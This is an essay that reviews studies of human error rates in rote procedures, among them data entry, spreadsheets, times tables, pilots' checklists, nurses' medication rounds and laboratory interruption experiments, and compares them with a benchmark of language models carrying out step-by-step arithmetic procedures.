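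The average covers a wide range. *Two Experiments in Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* lists error rates of 4.3% in an experiment with 92 spreadsheets, 5.6% in one with 42, 9.3% in one with 21, and 21% in one with 14. The low end comes from *Hitting the Wall*, in which Panko gave 72 business students the deliberately easy task of working out a bid for building a wall. Only 1.7% of their cells were wrong, but 38% of the spreadsheets contained an error.

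Those two numbers are consistent with errors scattered at random. At an average of 0.4 errors per spreadsheet, random scatter would leave about a third of the spreadsheets with at least one. The errors were therefore spread across the class rather than concentrated in a few spreadsheets, and the simple formula works here.

Panko treats spreadsheet errors as part of a general pattern in which people usually err in 1% to 5% of actions during simple but nontrivial mental work, such as writing, calculating and programming. Four large sets of industrial code inspections found errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines, within this range. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) gives a lower rate, 0.2% to 0.5%, for mechanical actions such as typing.

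For a comparison with models, the lower of the two ranges is the better match for rote work, because building a spreadsheet from a word problem also means working out what the formulas should be. In one of Panko's experiments, 45% of the errors were in logic, 31% were omissions and 23% were mechanical, such as typing errors or pointing to the wrong cell. In another, 3% were mechanical and more than half were omissions, mostly because people forgot one of several numbers in a densely worded instruction. Applying the two mechanical shares to the 3.9% average gives mechanical errors in roughly 0.1% to 0.9% of cells. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because it combines different studies.

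Typing errors probably make up such a small share because people correct many of them. If a formula takes 15 keystrokes and each has a 0.2% chance of going wrong, about 3% of formulas would contain a typing error, nearly as many as contain an error of any kind. Since most of the errors that survive are not typing errors, people must catch most of their typing errors as they go. Panko's rates describe finished work, after whatever checking people did unprompted.

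### Multiplication

Panko's online compilation is also where people find the claim, used in arguments about language models, that humans get five-digit multiplication wrong about 1.5% of the time. People usually quote this figure without describing the original experiment's design, and it is hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers counted, whether they set a time limit and whether people had paper.

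Multiplying two five-digit numbers on paper takes 25 single-digit products, about 20 carries and about 20 additions, or a little over 60 steps. If the 1.5% error rate is the share of whole problems that people got wrong, they would have erred on about one step in 4,000, which is very good for a person and would suggest that they checked their work. If it is the share of steps, they would have got about 60% of the answers wrong. A model that gets 1.5% of such problems wrong would match people on the first reading and be far more accurate on the second. The figure shouldn't serve as a human baseline until someone traces it to its original study.

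The data are better for the smallest steps. *Supplemental Data and Analyses*, the data file for a psychology experiment, lists the results of 39 people on 72 times-table problems from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. They got about 11% wrong overall. Nobody missed 2 × 2, but 44% (17 people) missed 6 × 9. Only 23% (9 people) missed 9 × 6, though some of that difference could be chance. Errors also depended on the size of the numbers, but larger numbers weren't always harder, since only 5% missed 9 × 9.

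These people had learned their times tables as children and still missed one answer in nine. The average time per problem was between 1.3 and 3.9 seconds, which leaves little time to check a doubtful answer or work it out from an easier one. The experiment therefore measures how well people remember their tables at speed. Someone doing homework on paper would take longer over 7 × 8 and would probably get it right more often.

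An anecdote about a longer calculation illustrates what such rates would do, though it can't supply an error rate. *i cant multiply 2573 by 389* (2022), a post on the mathematics-teaching blog Math with Bad Drawings, credits only one person with the right answer, 1,000,897. She was a trainee Latin teacher who had last studied maths at 15 but had spent much of the previous year teaching children to multiply two-digit numbers.

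The calculation needs 12 single-digit products, including 7 × 9 and 7 × 8. If a person got each one right as often as the 39 people did, they would have about a 24% chance of getting all 12 right, even without mistakes in carrying or adding. That estimate is too pessimistic for careful written work, and it treats errors as independent, although people who don't know 7 × 8 are likely to be unsure of 7 × 9 too. But it shows why not knowing a few products well matters so much in long multiplication, and why recent practice might help more than a maths degree.

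Working without paper adds another source of error. In 1978 experiments by the psychologist Graham Hitch, people adding multi-digit numbers in their heads tended to forget partial results while they worked on other columns. Someone with a pencil can write those results down. A language model without tools also writes down its working, so the fairest human comparison is a person with paper.

### Counting ballots

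Counting ballots by hand requires almost no skill. The counter sees which candidate the voter marked and adds one to that candidate's total, hundreds of times in a row. Election offices use hand counts to check machines, so the accuracy of these counts also matters outside this comparison.

In 2012 Stephen Goggin, Michael Byrne and Juan Gilbert tested hand-counting procedures like those election officials use in audits, with small groups of volunteers doing the counting. Error rates depended on the procedure and reached about 2%. Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues compared Wisconsin's original election counts with the statewide recounts of 2011 and 2016, and found that scanners had on average been more accurate than people in the original counts.

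Errors in a count can cancel out, unlike illegal moves in a Tower of Hanoi attempt, so the error in a total can be smaller than the per-step error rate. Suppose a team counts 1,000 ballots for one candidate and goes wrong on five of them, sometimes missing a vote and sometimes adding one. The per-step error rate is 0.5%, but the total will typically be off by only one to three votes. Errors in vote totals therefore understate how often people go wrong on individual ballots, and a 2% error in the total means at least that many errors on the ballots.

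### One very long calculation

William Shanks, who ran a boarding school in the north of England, spent years of his spare time calculating pi by hand. In 1873 he published 707 decimal places. He used a formula of John Machin's from 1706,

π/4 = 4 arctan(1/5) − arctan(1/239),

in which each arctangent is the sum of a long series of fractions that get smaller and smaller. Every term takes a couple of long divisions, carried out to hundreds of digits.

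In the mid-1940s D. F. Ferguson calculated pi with a different formula and found that his result stopped agreeing with Shanks's at the 528th decimal place. He checked his own work, and the fault was Shanks's. Everything from that place on, 180 digits, was wrong, and the error had stood for about 70 years. (Augustus De Morgan had noticed in Shanks's lifetime that the digits contained suspiciously few 7s.)

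Shanks got the final result of his pi calculation wrong, but his error rate per step was probably remarkably low. Reaching 707 places takes roughly 650 terms, about 500 for the first arctangent and 150 for the second. The divisions get shorter as the terms shrink, averaging about 350 digits. With two divisions per term, that is close to half a million digits, not counting the additions. If only one error survived, the rate is around one in 500,000 digits, hundreds of times lower than the rate for people typing forms.

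This needs a lot of caution, because one error could hide others in the later digits, and one run by one person is a tiny sample. Nobody knows how many errors Shanks made and then caught, or how much of his time he spent checking. He is also famous because he got so far, so his case shows what an exceptionally patient person can do, not what a typical person can. Still, it is evidence that people can carry out hundreds of thousands of steps by hand with very few errors. It is also consistent with Goedecke's guess that people who failed at a thousand moves would fail for lack of patience.

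### The rates together

| Task | Sample | Error rate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed and typeset documents | Reports and proofs, 1961 | Up to 0.17% of keystrokes | May include corrections by the typist |
| Tick-box answers, single entry (Paulsen and colleagues) | 398 questionnaires | 0.17% of questions | Form in view |
| Forms, single entry (Garza and colleagues) | Pooled studies | 0.29% of fields | Form in view |
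| Forms, double entry (Garza and colleagues) | Pooled studies | 0.14% of fields | Two typists and an adjudicator |
| Forms, optical scanning (Garza and colleagues) | Pooled studies | 0.74% of fields | Mostly done by software |
| Two entries compared, West Africa | Four sites, over a million values each | 0.015% to 2.12% of values | Counts errors by either typist |
| Medical record abstraction (Garza and colleagues) | Pooled studies | 6.57% of fields | Person must find and interpret the value |
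| Eight-digit numbers (Wiseman and colleagues) | 20 people | 4.3% of numbers | Number in view, with a distracting second task |
| Two- to five-digit numbers (Wiseman and colleagues) | 20 people | 38% of numbers | From memory |
| Building spreadsheets (Panko) | 967 people | 3.9% of cells | Person works out the formulas |
| Times tables | 39 people | 11% of answers | Timed, about two seconds each |
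| Hand-counting ballots | Volunteers in groups | Up to about 2% of the count | Errors can cancel |
| Calculating pi | William Shanks | Perhaps 1 in 500,000 digits | On paper, over years, with unknown checking |

The rows use different units, so dividing one rate by another is rarely safe. An eight-digit number contains eight chances to press the wrong key, and a spreadsheet cell can hold one digit or a long formula. The rows for typing forms and tick-box answers are the most relevant to a procedure in which the person has everything in view and nothing to decide. Judging by those rows, people working with ordinary care make roughly one to five errors per 1,000 entries. Shanks shows that a person who takes much more care can make far fewer.

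In these studies, only Shanks and, to a small extent, the people building spreadsheets followed a long chain of steps in which each depends on the last. A typist who gets field 40 wrong can still get field 41 right, whereas a mistake in the Tower of Hanoi or long multiplication can carry into later steps. Applying the clerical error rates to those procedures assumes that people are about as careful in them as in clerical work. Trials that give people and models the same clerical task would be a better guide.

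### Differences between people, and over a working day

People's error rates also vary widely around the average. In one experiment on recalling digits, the most accurate person made 71 errors in 8,000 digits (0.9%) and the least accurate made 2,231 (28%), more than 30 times as many. Even among the postgraduates in the number-entry experiment, a fairly uniform group, six of the 20 left no errors in the task with the number in view, while the other 14 left an average of nearly two each.

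Experience explains only part of this variation. Panko notes that in many studies inexperienced people make about twice as many errors as experienced ones, and that Swain and Guttmann saw little further improvement after about six months in a job. A factor of two is small compared with a factor of 30, or with the 140-fold difference between the West African sites. Much of the rest could come from how people approach the work, how tired they are and how the site organises it.

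These differences between people also affect the chance of completing a whole run without an error. If one clerk gets 0.1% of entries wrong and another gets 1% wrong, their chances of completing 255 entries without an error are 77% and 8%, which average about 43%. Applying the formula to their average error rate of 0.55% gives 25% instead. A pooled rate from many people therefore tends to understate how often people finish without an error.

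Error rates also change while a person works. In 2004 Alice Healy and colleagues published two experiments in which people typed four-digit numbers from a screen for a long session. In the first, people traded accuracy for speed, typing faster and making more errors as the session went on. The second separated the time before the first digit, when people read the number and prepare to type it, from the time to type the remaining digits. The time before the first digit fell in the first half of the session and rose in the second, which looks like practice followed by tiredness. The time to type the remaining digits kept falling, and so did accuracy.

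Physical fatigue doesn't fully explain this kind of decline. In a 2008 follow-up, Healy's group made the task slightly harder by complicating the keystroke that ended each number, and this counteracted the loss of accuracy, apparently because people had to keep paying attention. If boredom causes much of the decline, a person's error rate on the first 50 steps of a dull 1,000-step procedure will be lower than on the last 50.

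## Why do trained people skip steps or lose their place, and how often?

Pilots and nurses often have to remember which step comes next while colleagues talk and other jobs wait, whereas a typist copying a form can see the next field. Knowing which step comes next is called *place-keeping*, and people can fail at it even if they perform every step they attempt correctly. Observers have counted pilots' and nurses' departures from procedure during ordinary working days, but they differ a good deal in what they count.

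### Checklists on ordinary flights

For *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), Berman, an airline pilot, observed 60 airline flights from a spare seat in the cockpit. He recorded every deviation from the airline's manual that he could see, however small. He counted 899, an average of about 15 per flight: 194 in the use of checklists, 391 in monitoring (keeping track of the aircraft, its systems and the other pilot) and 314 in operating the aircraft.

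Pilots use a routine cockpit checklist mostly to recheck controls they have already set from memory in a fixed order, called the flow. One pilot reads out the most important items, and the other checks each one and answers aloud. At one airline, a flight involved ten checklists with 197 items, counting each challenge and each response separately. Dividing 3.2 checklist deviations per flight by 197 gives 1.6% per item. Dismukes and Berman put the true rate at probably well under 1%, because each item gives a pilot several chances to err, such as using the wrong words or not looking.

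Neither figure is the chance of skipping an item, because the 194 cases include other kinds of error. In 48 of them the pilots skipped the flow and used the checklist as a list of things to do, and in 43 a pilot answered without looking properly or gave an untrue answer. Someone left out an item, did only part of it or worded the response wrongly in only 42 cases. If every flight had 197 items, those 42 cases came from 11,820 opportunities, a rate of about 0.4%. This is close to the 0.3% that THERP gives for omitting an item from a long check-off list.

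The agreement is encouraging, but it depends on what counts as an item. Counting only the 80 challenges raises the rate to 0.9%. The 197 items also come from one aircraft type at one airline, while Berman observed six types at three airlines.

Other steps in the same cockpits went wrong far more often. As an aircraft nears its assigned altitude, a pilot must call out "1,000 feet to go". Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots missed this call, or made it only after an automatic chime reminded them, about a third of the time. The pilot has a few seconds to make the call, usually has other things to watch, and knows that the chime almost always works. A single per-step error rate for pilots following procedures would hide the nearly hundredfold difference in error rates between this call and an ordinary checklist item.

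The deviations also clustered. No checklist deviations occurred on 32% of flights, while some flights had as many as 13. If each of 197 items had an independent 1.6% chance of going wrong, only about 4% of flights would have had none. This seems to be partly because some crews were stricter than others, since crews that deviated more before take-off also tended to deviate more afterwards (a correlation of 0.54). As at the West African data-entry sites, error-free runs were more common than one would expect from the average rate.

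Two features of the count limit its use as a baseline. Berman usually couldn't tell an accident from a deliberate short cut, so he recorded both. Running a checklist from memory, which happened 17 times, may be a choice rather than a slip. He also recorded deviations that had no visible effect beyond weakening a safeguard, which made up 89% of deviations in a sample of 31 flights. Leaving those out reduces the count from about 17 per flight to under two. Safety auditors reported a similar rate in 1999, an average of 1.84 errors per flight over 314 flights, so the observer's counting rule can change the result almost tenfold.

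### Medicines on hospital wards

For *Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity of medication administration errors* (2010), Johanna Westbrook and colleagues had observers watch 98 nurses prepare and give 4,271 doses on six wards of two Sydney teaching hospitals. Nurses made at least one procedural failure, such as not checking who the patient was, on 74.4% of doses. The researchers also compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts and found at least one clinical error, such as a wrong dose or a dose at the wrong time, on 25.0% of doses.

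These rates are per dose, and each dose takes many steps. Assuming ten steps for illustration, a 74% chance of at least one procedural failure would require an error rate of about 13% per step, more than 30 times the rate at which pilots got checklist items wrong. Slips are unlikely to be that common in practised work. A better explanation is that nurses regularly skip certain checks because they already know the patient or because nobody on the ward does them. Westbrook's team also found that more experienced nurses had higher rates of procedural failure, as one would expect if people learn shortcuts on the job.

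The smaller study *The impact of interruptions on medication errors in hospitals* found at least one procedural failure in 34% of 56 medication events and a clinical error in two (3.6%). The difference from the Sydney results could be due to the wards, the counting rules or, for the clinical errors, chance.

Westbrook mainly studied interruptions, which affected 53% of doses. Nurses had a procedural failure on 69.6% of uninterrupted doses and on 84.6% of doses with three interruptions. For clinical errors, the figures were 25.3% and 38.9%. But interrupted doses overall had clinical errors about 25% of the time, the same as uninterrupted ones. The increase in clinical errors appears among the few doses with several interruptions (175 doses had three) and in the team's statistical model, which put it at 12.7% per interruption. Because the team only observed nurses, they couldn't rule out that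 complicated doses take longer and therefore have both more interruptions and more errors.

### Red signals

Train drivers show how low an error rate can be. Railways record a *signal passed at danger* when a train passes a red light without permission. As with incident reports from nuclear plants, a count of these events is not enough to calculate an error rate. That also requires the number of red signals at which drivers stopped correctly, which is much harder to obtain.

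Rough arithmetic still gives an upper limit. At THERP's 0.003 per step, a driver who meets ten red signals a shift and works 200 shifts a year would run six of them a year, which no railway would tolerate. Running one in a 25-year career would be a rate of 1 in 50,000. These inputs are made up, and the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower, but it must be far below the rate for skipping a checklist item.

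Stopping at a red signal is an unusually easy step to get right, because the driver has one thing to do, the signal itself is the reminder, and everyone involved knows how serious a failure could be. The psychologist James Reason notes in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his 2008 book *The Human Contribution*, that British studies traced a very large share of failures to stop to a small number of signals. He concludes that the problem lies less with error-prone drivers than with signals that are hard to see or badly placed. Drivers also sometimes see a red signal as green because it has always been green when they passed it before, and Reason connects such errors with the Harrow rail disaster of 1952.

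Accident records also lack this denominator. Dismukes and Berman (2008), in *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, looked at 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to the crew. In five, the crew forgot a critical task and the checklist did not catch it. Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes (2003) analyzed a random sample of 1,299 reports to a US aviation safety system and found that 75, about 6%, described a pilot's memory failure. Both figures suggest that forgetting is a significant part of what goes wrong in aviation.

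| What observers counted | Events | Opportunities | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist item omitted, incomplete or wrong | 42 | About 11,800 items | 0.4% |
| Checklist not started by the pilot responsible | 13 | About 600 checklists | 2% |
| Checklist run from memory | 17 | About 600 checklists | 3% |
| "1,000 feet to go" call late or missing | About 140 | Not counted exactly | About 33% |
| Dose with a clinical error, Sydney | 1,067 | 4,271 doses | 25% |
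| Dose with a procedural failure, Sydney | 3,177 | 4,271 doses | 74% |
| Red signal passed | Not given | Not given | Probably far below 0.3% |

The cockpit denominators assume that every flight had the same checklists as the airline with 197 items.

### Norman's and Reason's theories of slips

Counts of deviations don't explain why practiced people make them. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) describe a surge of interest in human error after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, singling out a 1980 conference, a 1981 paper by Donald Norman, and a 1982 book by Reason and Klara Mycielska. Norman and Reason both studied slips people made in everyday life.

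Norman explains slips using the *schema*, a stored routine for a familiar action. The schema for making tea contains smaller ones, such as filling the kettle. When someone decides to make tea, the large schema activates the smaller ones, and each runs when the conditions are right. Several schemas can be active at once, so a person can butter toast while the kettle boils. Norman sorted slips by where this process fails. The person may form the intention too loosely or misjudge the situation. The wrong schema may become active, or the right one may fade. The right schemas may also be active but run at the wrong moment or get mixed together.

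One result is the *capture error*, in which a stronger habit takes over from the intended action. In an example Norman popularized, someone counting pages at a photocopier went "eight, nine, ten, jack, queen, king" after playing cards. Both routines are the same up to ten, and after that the person followed the more recently practised one. Capture errors can also be fatal. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales drove a double-decker under a low railway bridge on a route he normally drove in a single-decker, tearing off the top deck and killing six passengers.

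People also perform the right action on the wrong object, usually one that looks similar or is close by. Norman attributed this to describing the target too vaguely. If the intention amounts to "put it in the container", a sugar bowl fits as well as a coffee cup. Sometimes people confuse two objects with each other. Reason quotes a 1711 account of a man who meant to keep an odd pebble and put away his watch, but threw the watch into the Thames and pocketed the pebble.

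People forget what they meant to do to different degrees. They may have a vague sense that something needs doing, or stand in front of an open fridge with no idea why. Often they carry out most of a plan but miss a step, and later find the letter they meant to post still on the hall table. People rarely act on an intention immediately, so they have to remember it until the right time. Reason regards this kind of memory as especially prone to failure.

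A person can also lose their place. Someone in the shower may not remember whether they have already used shampoo, because their mind was elsewhere and the shampoo has rinsed away. They skip a step if they think they are further along than they are, and repeat one if they think they are less far along. Reason adds that too much attention can cause the same errors, because a person who stops in the middle of an automatic routine to ask "where am I?" may get the answer wrong.

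All of these are failures of what Reason calls skill-based performance, in which a practised routine runs with little conscious control. He separates it from rule-based performance, where people apply a known rule to a familiar problem, and knowledge-based performance, where they have to work something out. Where a skilled routine could continue in more than one way, the person has to pay attention briefly. Otherwise they tend to continue in the most familiar way. Reason calls the general principle *under-specification*: when something needed for the correct action is missing, people fall back on an action that is frequent, familiar and suited to the setting.

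The theory therefore predicts that a trained person's errors will usually look like sensible behaviour from some other occasion. It would count against the theory if practised people often did things that belonged to no routine. But most of the evidence came from people reporting their own slips, so it leaves out those that nobody noticed and probably includes too many funny ones.

In 1993, Erik Hollnagel classified errors using only what an observer can see. Bolton (2017), in *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior*, lists his categories, which include errors of timing, omission, jumping forward to a later step, jumping back to an earlier one, repeating the last step, and intrusion, which means doing something that is not in the plan. Longer errors are combinations of these. For example, a reversal is a skip followed by a jump back, and losing one's place is a string of skips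 and jumps. Unlike Reason's categories, which require a judgement about what the person was thinking, Hollnagel's require only the procedure and a record of what happened, so an analyst can apply them to anything that carries out steps, including a language model.

### The step after the goal

People tend to forget steps that come after they have got what they wanted. For example, they take the photocopies and leave the original on the glass, or take the money from a cash machine and leave the card. This is called a *post-completion error*. It is a good test of theories of slips because the person knows the step perfectly well, so a theory has to explain why they skip that step in particular.

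In *A Working Memory Model of a Common Procedural Error* (1997), Michael Byrne and Susan Bovair studied this error by training people to operate a fictional weapons console in the style of Star Trek. To destroy an enemy ship, the operator had to charge the weapon, adjust it, track the target and fire. After a hit, the operator still had to switch off the tracking system before leaving the console. People knew this step and still forgot it, more often than they forgot the matching step in a version of the task where it did not come after the goal. They made the error more often when they had to hold something else in memory at the same time.

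Byrne and Bovair explained this with a computer model in which a goal keeps its steps active in memory. When the ship blows up, the goal is achieved and no longer keeps the remaining step active. The operator then has to remember that step from its leftover activation, and is less likely to do so when memory is crowded.

Many cash machines use a remedy that fits this account. They return the card before the money, so customers no longer have to remember the card after they have reached their goal. This requires no extra training or care from the customer.

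One error-prone step can reduce the chance of a clean run as much as many ordinary steps combined. If each of 20 steps has a 0.3% chance of error, the chance of a clean run is 94%. If the last step instead has a 5% chance of error (a figure chosen for illustration), the chance of a clean run falls to 90%, and that step contributes almost as much risk as the other 19 together. An average error rate for the procedure would not show how much of the risk comes from that step.

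### Interruptions of a few seconds

Errors in well-practised tasks are so rare that they are hard to study in the laboratory. To get enough of them, Botvinick and Bylsma had each participant make 50 real cups of coffee. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, designed a task that produces errors faster.

The steps follow the letters of the word UNRAVEL, so anyone who can spell it knows their order. At each step the person sees a letter and a digit and answers a question about them with one key press. The question at U is whether one of the characters is underlined or italic, at N whether the letter is near the start of the alphabet or far from it, and at R whether the coloured character is red or yellow. After L the sequence starts again at U. The person has to remember their place, because nothing on the screen shows which step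 comes next and every screen contains an answer to all seven questions. Each step has its own pair of keys, so the key pressed also shows which step the person thought they were on.

This let Altmann and colleagues separate *sequence errors*, in which the person does the wrong step, from *nonsequence errors*, in which they do the right step but answer the question wrongly. They scored each step against the one before it, so a person who loses their place once gets one error, not one for every later step. For example, someone who goes from U to R makes one error by skipping N, and makes no further error if they continue correctly to A.

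About every six steps, an interruption replaced the task. The student had to type a short code, press Return, and resume where they had left off. In the first experiment, 200 students typed four-character codes, which took 4.4 seconds on average. In the second, another 100 typed two letters, which took 2.8 seconds. Each student did about 264 steps and had 40 interruptions.

| | Interruption | Sequence errors, first step afterwards | Sequence errors, next four steps |
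|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (200 people) | 4.4 seconds | 5.8% | 1.8% |
| Experiment 2 (100 people) | 2.8 seconds | 4.3% | 2.0% |

A three-second interruption doubled the rate of sequence errors and a four-second one tripled it, but only on the first step afterwards. Interruptions had no effect on nonsequence errors. People who resumed at the right step answered its question as accurately as usual, so the interruptions made them lose their place without making them worse at the individual steps.

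People lost their place about equally often at N and R, even though N takes longer and produces more wrong answers because people have to search through the alphabet in their heads. A hard step is evidently no more likely than an easy one to make people forget where they are.

Fading memory can't be the whole explanation, because the interruption in the second experiment lasted almost exactly as long as one ordinary step, so people had no longer than usual to forget. Altmann and colleagues propose that attention to the current step keeps the neighbouring steps active in memory, and that even a brief switch to something else removes that support. This resembles Byrne and Bovair's explanation, in which a step loses support once the goal is met.

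The kind of error also changed. In uninterrupted stretches, people were more likely to skip one step than to repeat one. Straight after an interruption, repeating was more common, though in the second experiment the difference was too small to be reliable. In both conditions, small displacements were more frequent than large ones. Errors of one step always outnumbered errors of two, and errors of three were generally the rarest. People who lose their place usually have a rough idea of where they were. (The cycle has only seven steps, so a jump back of three looks the same as a jump forward of four, and the largest displacements are ambiguous.)

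Interruptions raised the error rate, but most errors happened on steps that did not follow one. At the rates in the first experiment, each person would make about 2.3 sequence errors on the 40 steps that followed interruptions and about 4 on the other 224. Removing every interruption would have prevented roughly a quarter of all these errors. A single interruption also adds little to the risk of error in a long procedure. With a 1.8% error rate, the chance of getting through 20 steps without losing one's place is 70%, and one four-second interruption lowers it to 67%.

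The 1.8% is not a good estimate of a careful person's error rate, because the experiment was meant to produce errors. After each block of about 66 steps, Altmann and colleagues told anyone who had scored above 90% to go faster. Participants also could not mark the last step they had completed, which is the simplest way to keep one's place. The comparison between interrupted and uninterrupted steps is sounder than either rate on its own, because everyone worked under the same instructions and the computer chose when to interrupt. The hospital study did not control the timing, so busy or difficult moments could have caused the interruptions.

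### Which conditions make slips more likely

Reason names three conditions behind absent-minded errors: a habitual task in familiar surroundings, attention taken up by a worry or a distraction, and a change in the plan or the surroundings. Practising a habitual task makes errors rarer, but it also allows people to work without paying attention, so they can miss a change of plan. For example, a nurse who has given the same dose every morning for a month may give it again on the morning the doctor halves it.

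Habit can cause errors in rote procedures because many of them differ only slightly from something the person already knows. Someone filling in a new version of a familiar form, with two boxes swapped, may follow the old habit, which would not happen with an entirely unfamiliar form. Reason lists departures from a routine and altered local conditions among the situations where habits are most likely to intrude.

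Dismukes and Berman found no significant increase in airline pilots' deviations on flights that were running late, and longer flights did not have more of them. Pilots in their first year in a particular seat and aircraft type made about as many deviations as the others, but all three airlines hired only experienced pilots, so this result may not apply to novices. Working with a stranger seems to matter more. Crews on their first day together averaged 18.6 deviations per flight, against 13.9 for other crews. However, the sample included only 18 first-day flights, and most of the difference was in operating the aircraft, where coordination matters most, rather than in using checklists.

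According to Reason, stress, fatigue, heat and noise make errors more likely but are not necessary for them. He reports that, apart from failures to recall names and words, slips and lapses are more common among the young, perhaps because older people rely more on lists, calendars and notes.

Memory aids probably help people keep their place. One major airline used a mechanical checklist on which pilots flicked a switch after each item to turn off the light beside it, so only the remaining items stayed lit. Newer aircraft have electronic checklists that sense some settings automatically. Dismukes and Berman expected both kinds to reduce omissions but could not measure this, since only one of Berman's 60 flights had an electronic checklist. THERP's lower omission rates for lists with a check-off column are based on the same idea.

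### Which errors are common and which are rare

Reason says omission is the most common error. He expects this because a person can drop a step while planning, while holding the intention in memory, while carrying out the sequence, or by failing to notice afterwards that it is missing. A wrong action has fewer ways to arise. He also estimates that about 40% of absent-minded slips are intrusions of a strong habit. One error can be both, because omission describes what an observer sees and habit intrusion describes the cause. For example, someone who drives straight home out of habit has omitted a planned stop at the shop.

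| Form of error | How common among trained people | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a step out | The most frequent form overall | Reason's review; more skips than repeats when nobody interrupts (Altmann and colleagues) |
| Following a stronger habit | About 40% of absent-minded slips | Reason's estimate |
| Repeating a step | Less common than skipping, except just after an interruption | Altmann and colleagues |
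| Forgetting the step after the goal | Raised at that one step, especially under memory load | Byrne and Bovair |
| Resuming several steps away | Rarer the greater the distance | Altmann and colleagues |
| Forgetting to start a whole checklist | 13 in about 600 | Dismukes and Berman |
| Acting on a similar object, swapping two actions | Well documented, but without a reliable frequency | Norman's and Reason's examples |

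The best-supported result in the table is the order of the place-keeping rows. Altmann's error data come from 300 people and roughly 79,000 steps, with a computer recording each key press. Reason's 40% is a share of only the slips that people noticed. Skipped steps are harder to notice than errors like putting the kettle in the fridge, so his figures probably understate the share of human errors that are omissions.

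## How often do language models err when they are given the steps?

Researchers can run a language model through the same procedure thousands of times, which they cannot do with a pilot. Few have done so with every step supplied, because most tests require the model to work out at least some of the steps. The largest test that supplies every step uses arithmetic.

### Arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps

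*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi et al., May 2026) tested 15 models on the same 55,000 procedures. Each procedure starts with two numbers, S1 and S2. Each later line makes a new value by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two earlier ones, such as S5 = S4 − S2, and the model must return the last value. The prompt told the models to carry out every line in order and write down each intermediate result. A program computed the correct answer, and a run counted as correct only if the model's first answer matched it to three decimal places.

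Mean accuracy fell from 63% for procedures of 5 steps to 20% for procedures of 95 steps. It also dropped by about 24 percentage points when a step could use values from up to seven steps earlier, instead of only the most recent ones. People lose digits from memory, while a model that has written down its earlier values still has them but must pick the right one from a growing list of similar values.

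The type of operation mattered even more. Models scored about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. Some products ran to 190 digits, and a multiplication that large has many chances for error even though it counts as a single step.

Part of the fall in accuracy on longer procedures may come from the scoring. For decimal inputs, the reference program uses ordinary computer arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits, so the scoring could count an exact answer to a very large product as wrong. The program also skips any line that causes an error, such as a division by zero. Long procedures probably run into these problems more often than short ones.

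All 15 models have weights that anyone can download, and Panda and colleagues tested no commercial frontier models. The table shows nine of the 15.

| Model | Accuracy over all lengths | Change in share of runs with a readable answer, from 5 to 95 steps |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.0% | −13.3 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | −12.5 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56.3% | −12.1 points |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 38.6% | −4.4 points |
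| Nemotron-3-Nano (30B) | 33.8% | −39.9 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 19.7% | −60.8 points |
| Sarvam-30B | 12.1% | −51.0 points |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 2.0% | +4.8 points |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.5% | −15.3 points |

### Missing answers, early answers and missing steps

Many of the failures were missing answers rather than wrong sums. Between 5 and 95 steps, the share of runs that produced a readable answer fell by about 25 points on average, and mean accuracy fell by 43 points. Missing answers could therefore explain at most a little over half of the decline in accuracy. The true share is smaller, because some of those runs would have ended in a wrong answer anyway.

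Some models answered too soon. gpt-oss-120b, the most accurate of the 15, often gave its answer at the start of its output without writing out the steps. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it contains instructions both to show every step and to output only the answer.

Some models left steps out. Panda and colleagues compared the number of labelled steps in each output with the length of the procedure. As procedures grew from 5 to 95 steps, the share of runs with exactly the right number fell by 54 percentage points for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and by 57 for the 7B DeepSeek model, mostly because the outputs had too few steps. The count misses any step that a model wrote without a label such as "Step 12".

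Models almost never corrected an answer after giving it. Accepting any correct answer in the output, not just the first, raised mean accuracy by only 0.03 points. That figure doesn't include corrections models made in their working before they answered.

### From accuracy to an error rate per step

Solving the formula (1 − p)^N for p gives p = 1 − A^(1/N), where A is the accuracy after N steps. For the two ends of the arithmetic test the results are

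1 − 0.63^(1/5) ≈ 8.8% and 1 − 0.20^(1/95) ≈ 1.7%.

The models' error rate per step can't be both 8.8% and 1.7%. At 8.8%, a model would finish 95 steps correctly about once in 6,500 runs, rather than the observed one in five. At 1.7%, it would score 92% on 5-step procedures, rather than the observed 63%.

Most of the conflict comes from averaging. If a third of all attempts failed regardless of length and the rest had a constant 1.3% error rate per step, mean accuracy would be 63% at 5 steps and 20% at 95, as measured. Two unknowns can always reproduce two numbers, so the match is no evidence for this particular split. But the data do include models that fail at almost any length. Mistral-7B and Olmo-3-7B score 2% or less overall, so their accuracy can barely decline as procedures get longer. They lower the average at every length, but each lost point raises the estimate of p sharply at 5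 steps and hardly changes it at 95.

Failures that aren't step errors also distort the step error rate. A run that stops early, at step 60, or reaches the right value but never reports it in the required form, lowers accuracy just as a wrong subtraction does. Neither failure shows how often a model gets a step wrong when it attempts one.

Looking at one model at a time removes the averaging problem but not this one. For gpt-oss-120b, 60% accuracy across the ten lengths corresponds to a constant error rate of about 1.1% per step, counting every kind of failure. A clerk typing forms gets about 0.3% of fields wrong, but typing a field is much easier than dividing one long decimal by another.

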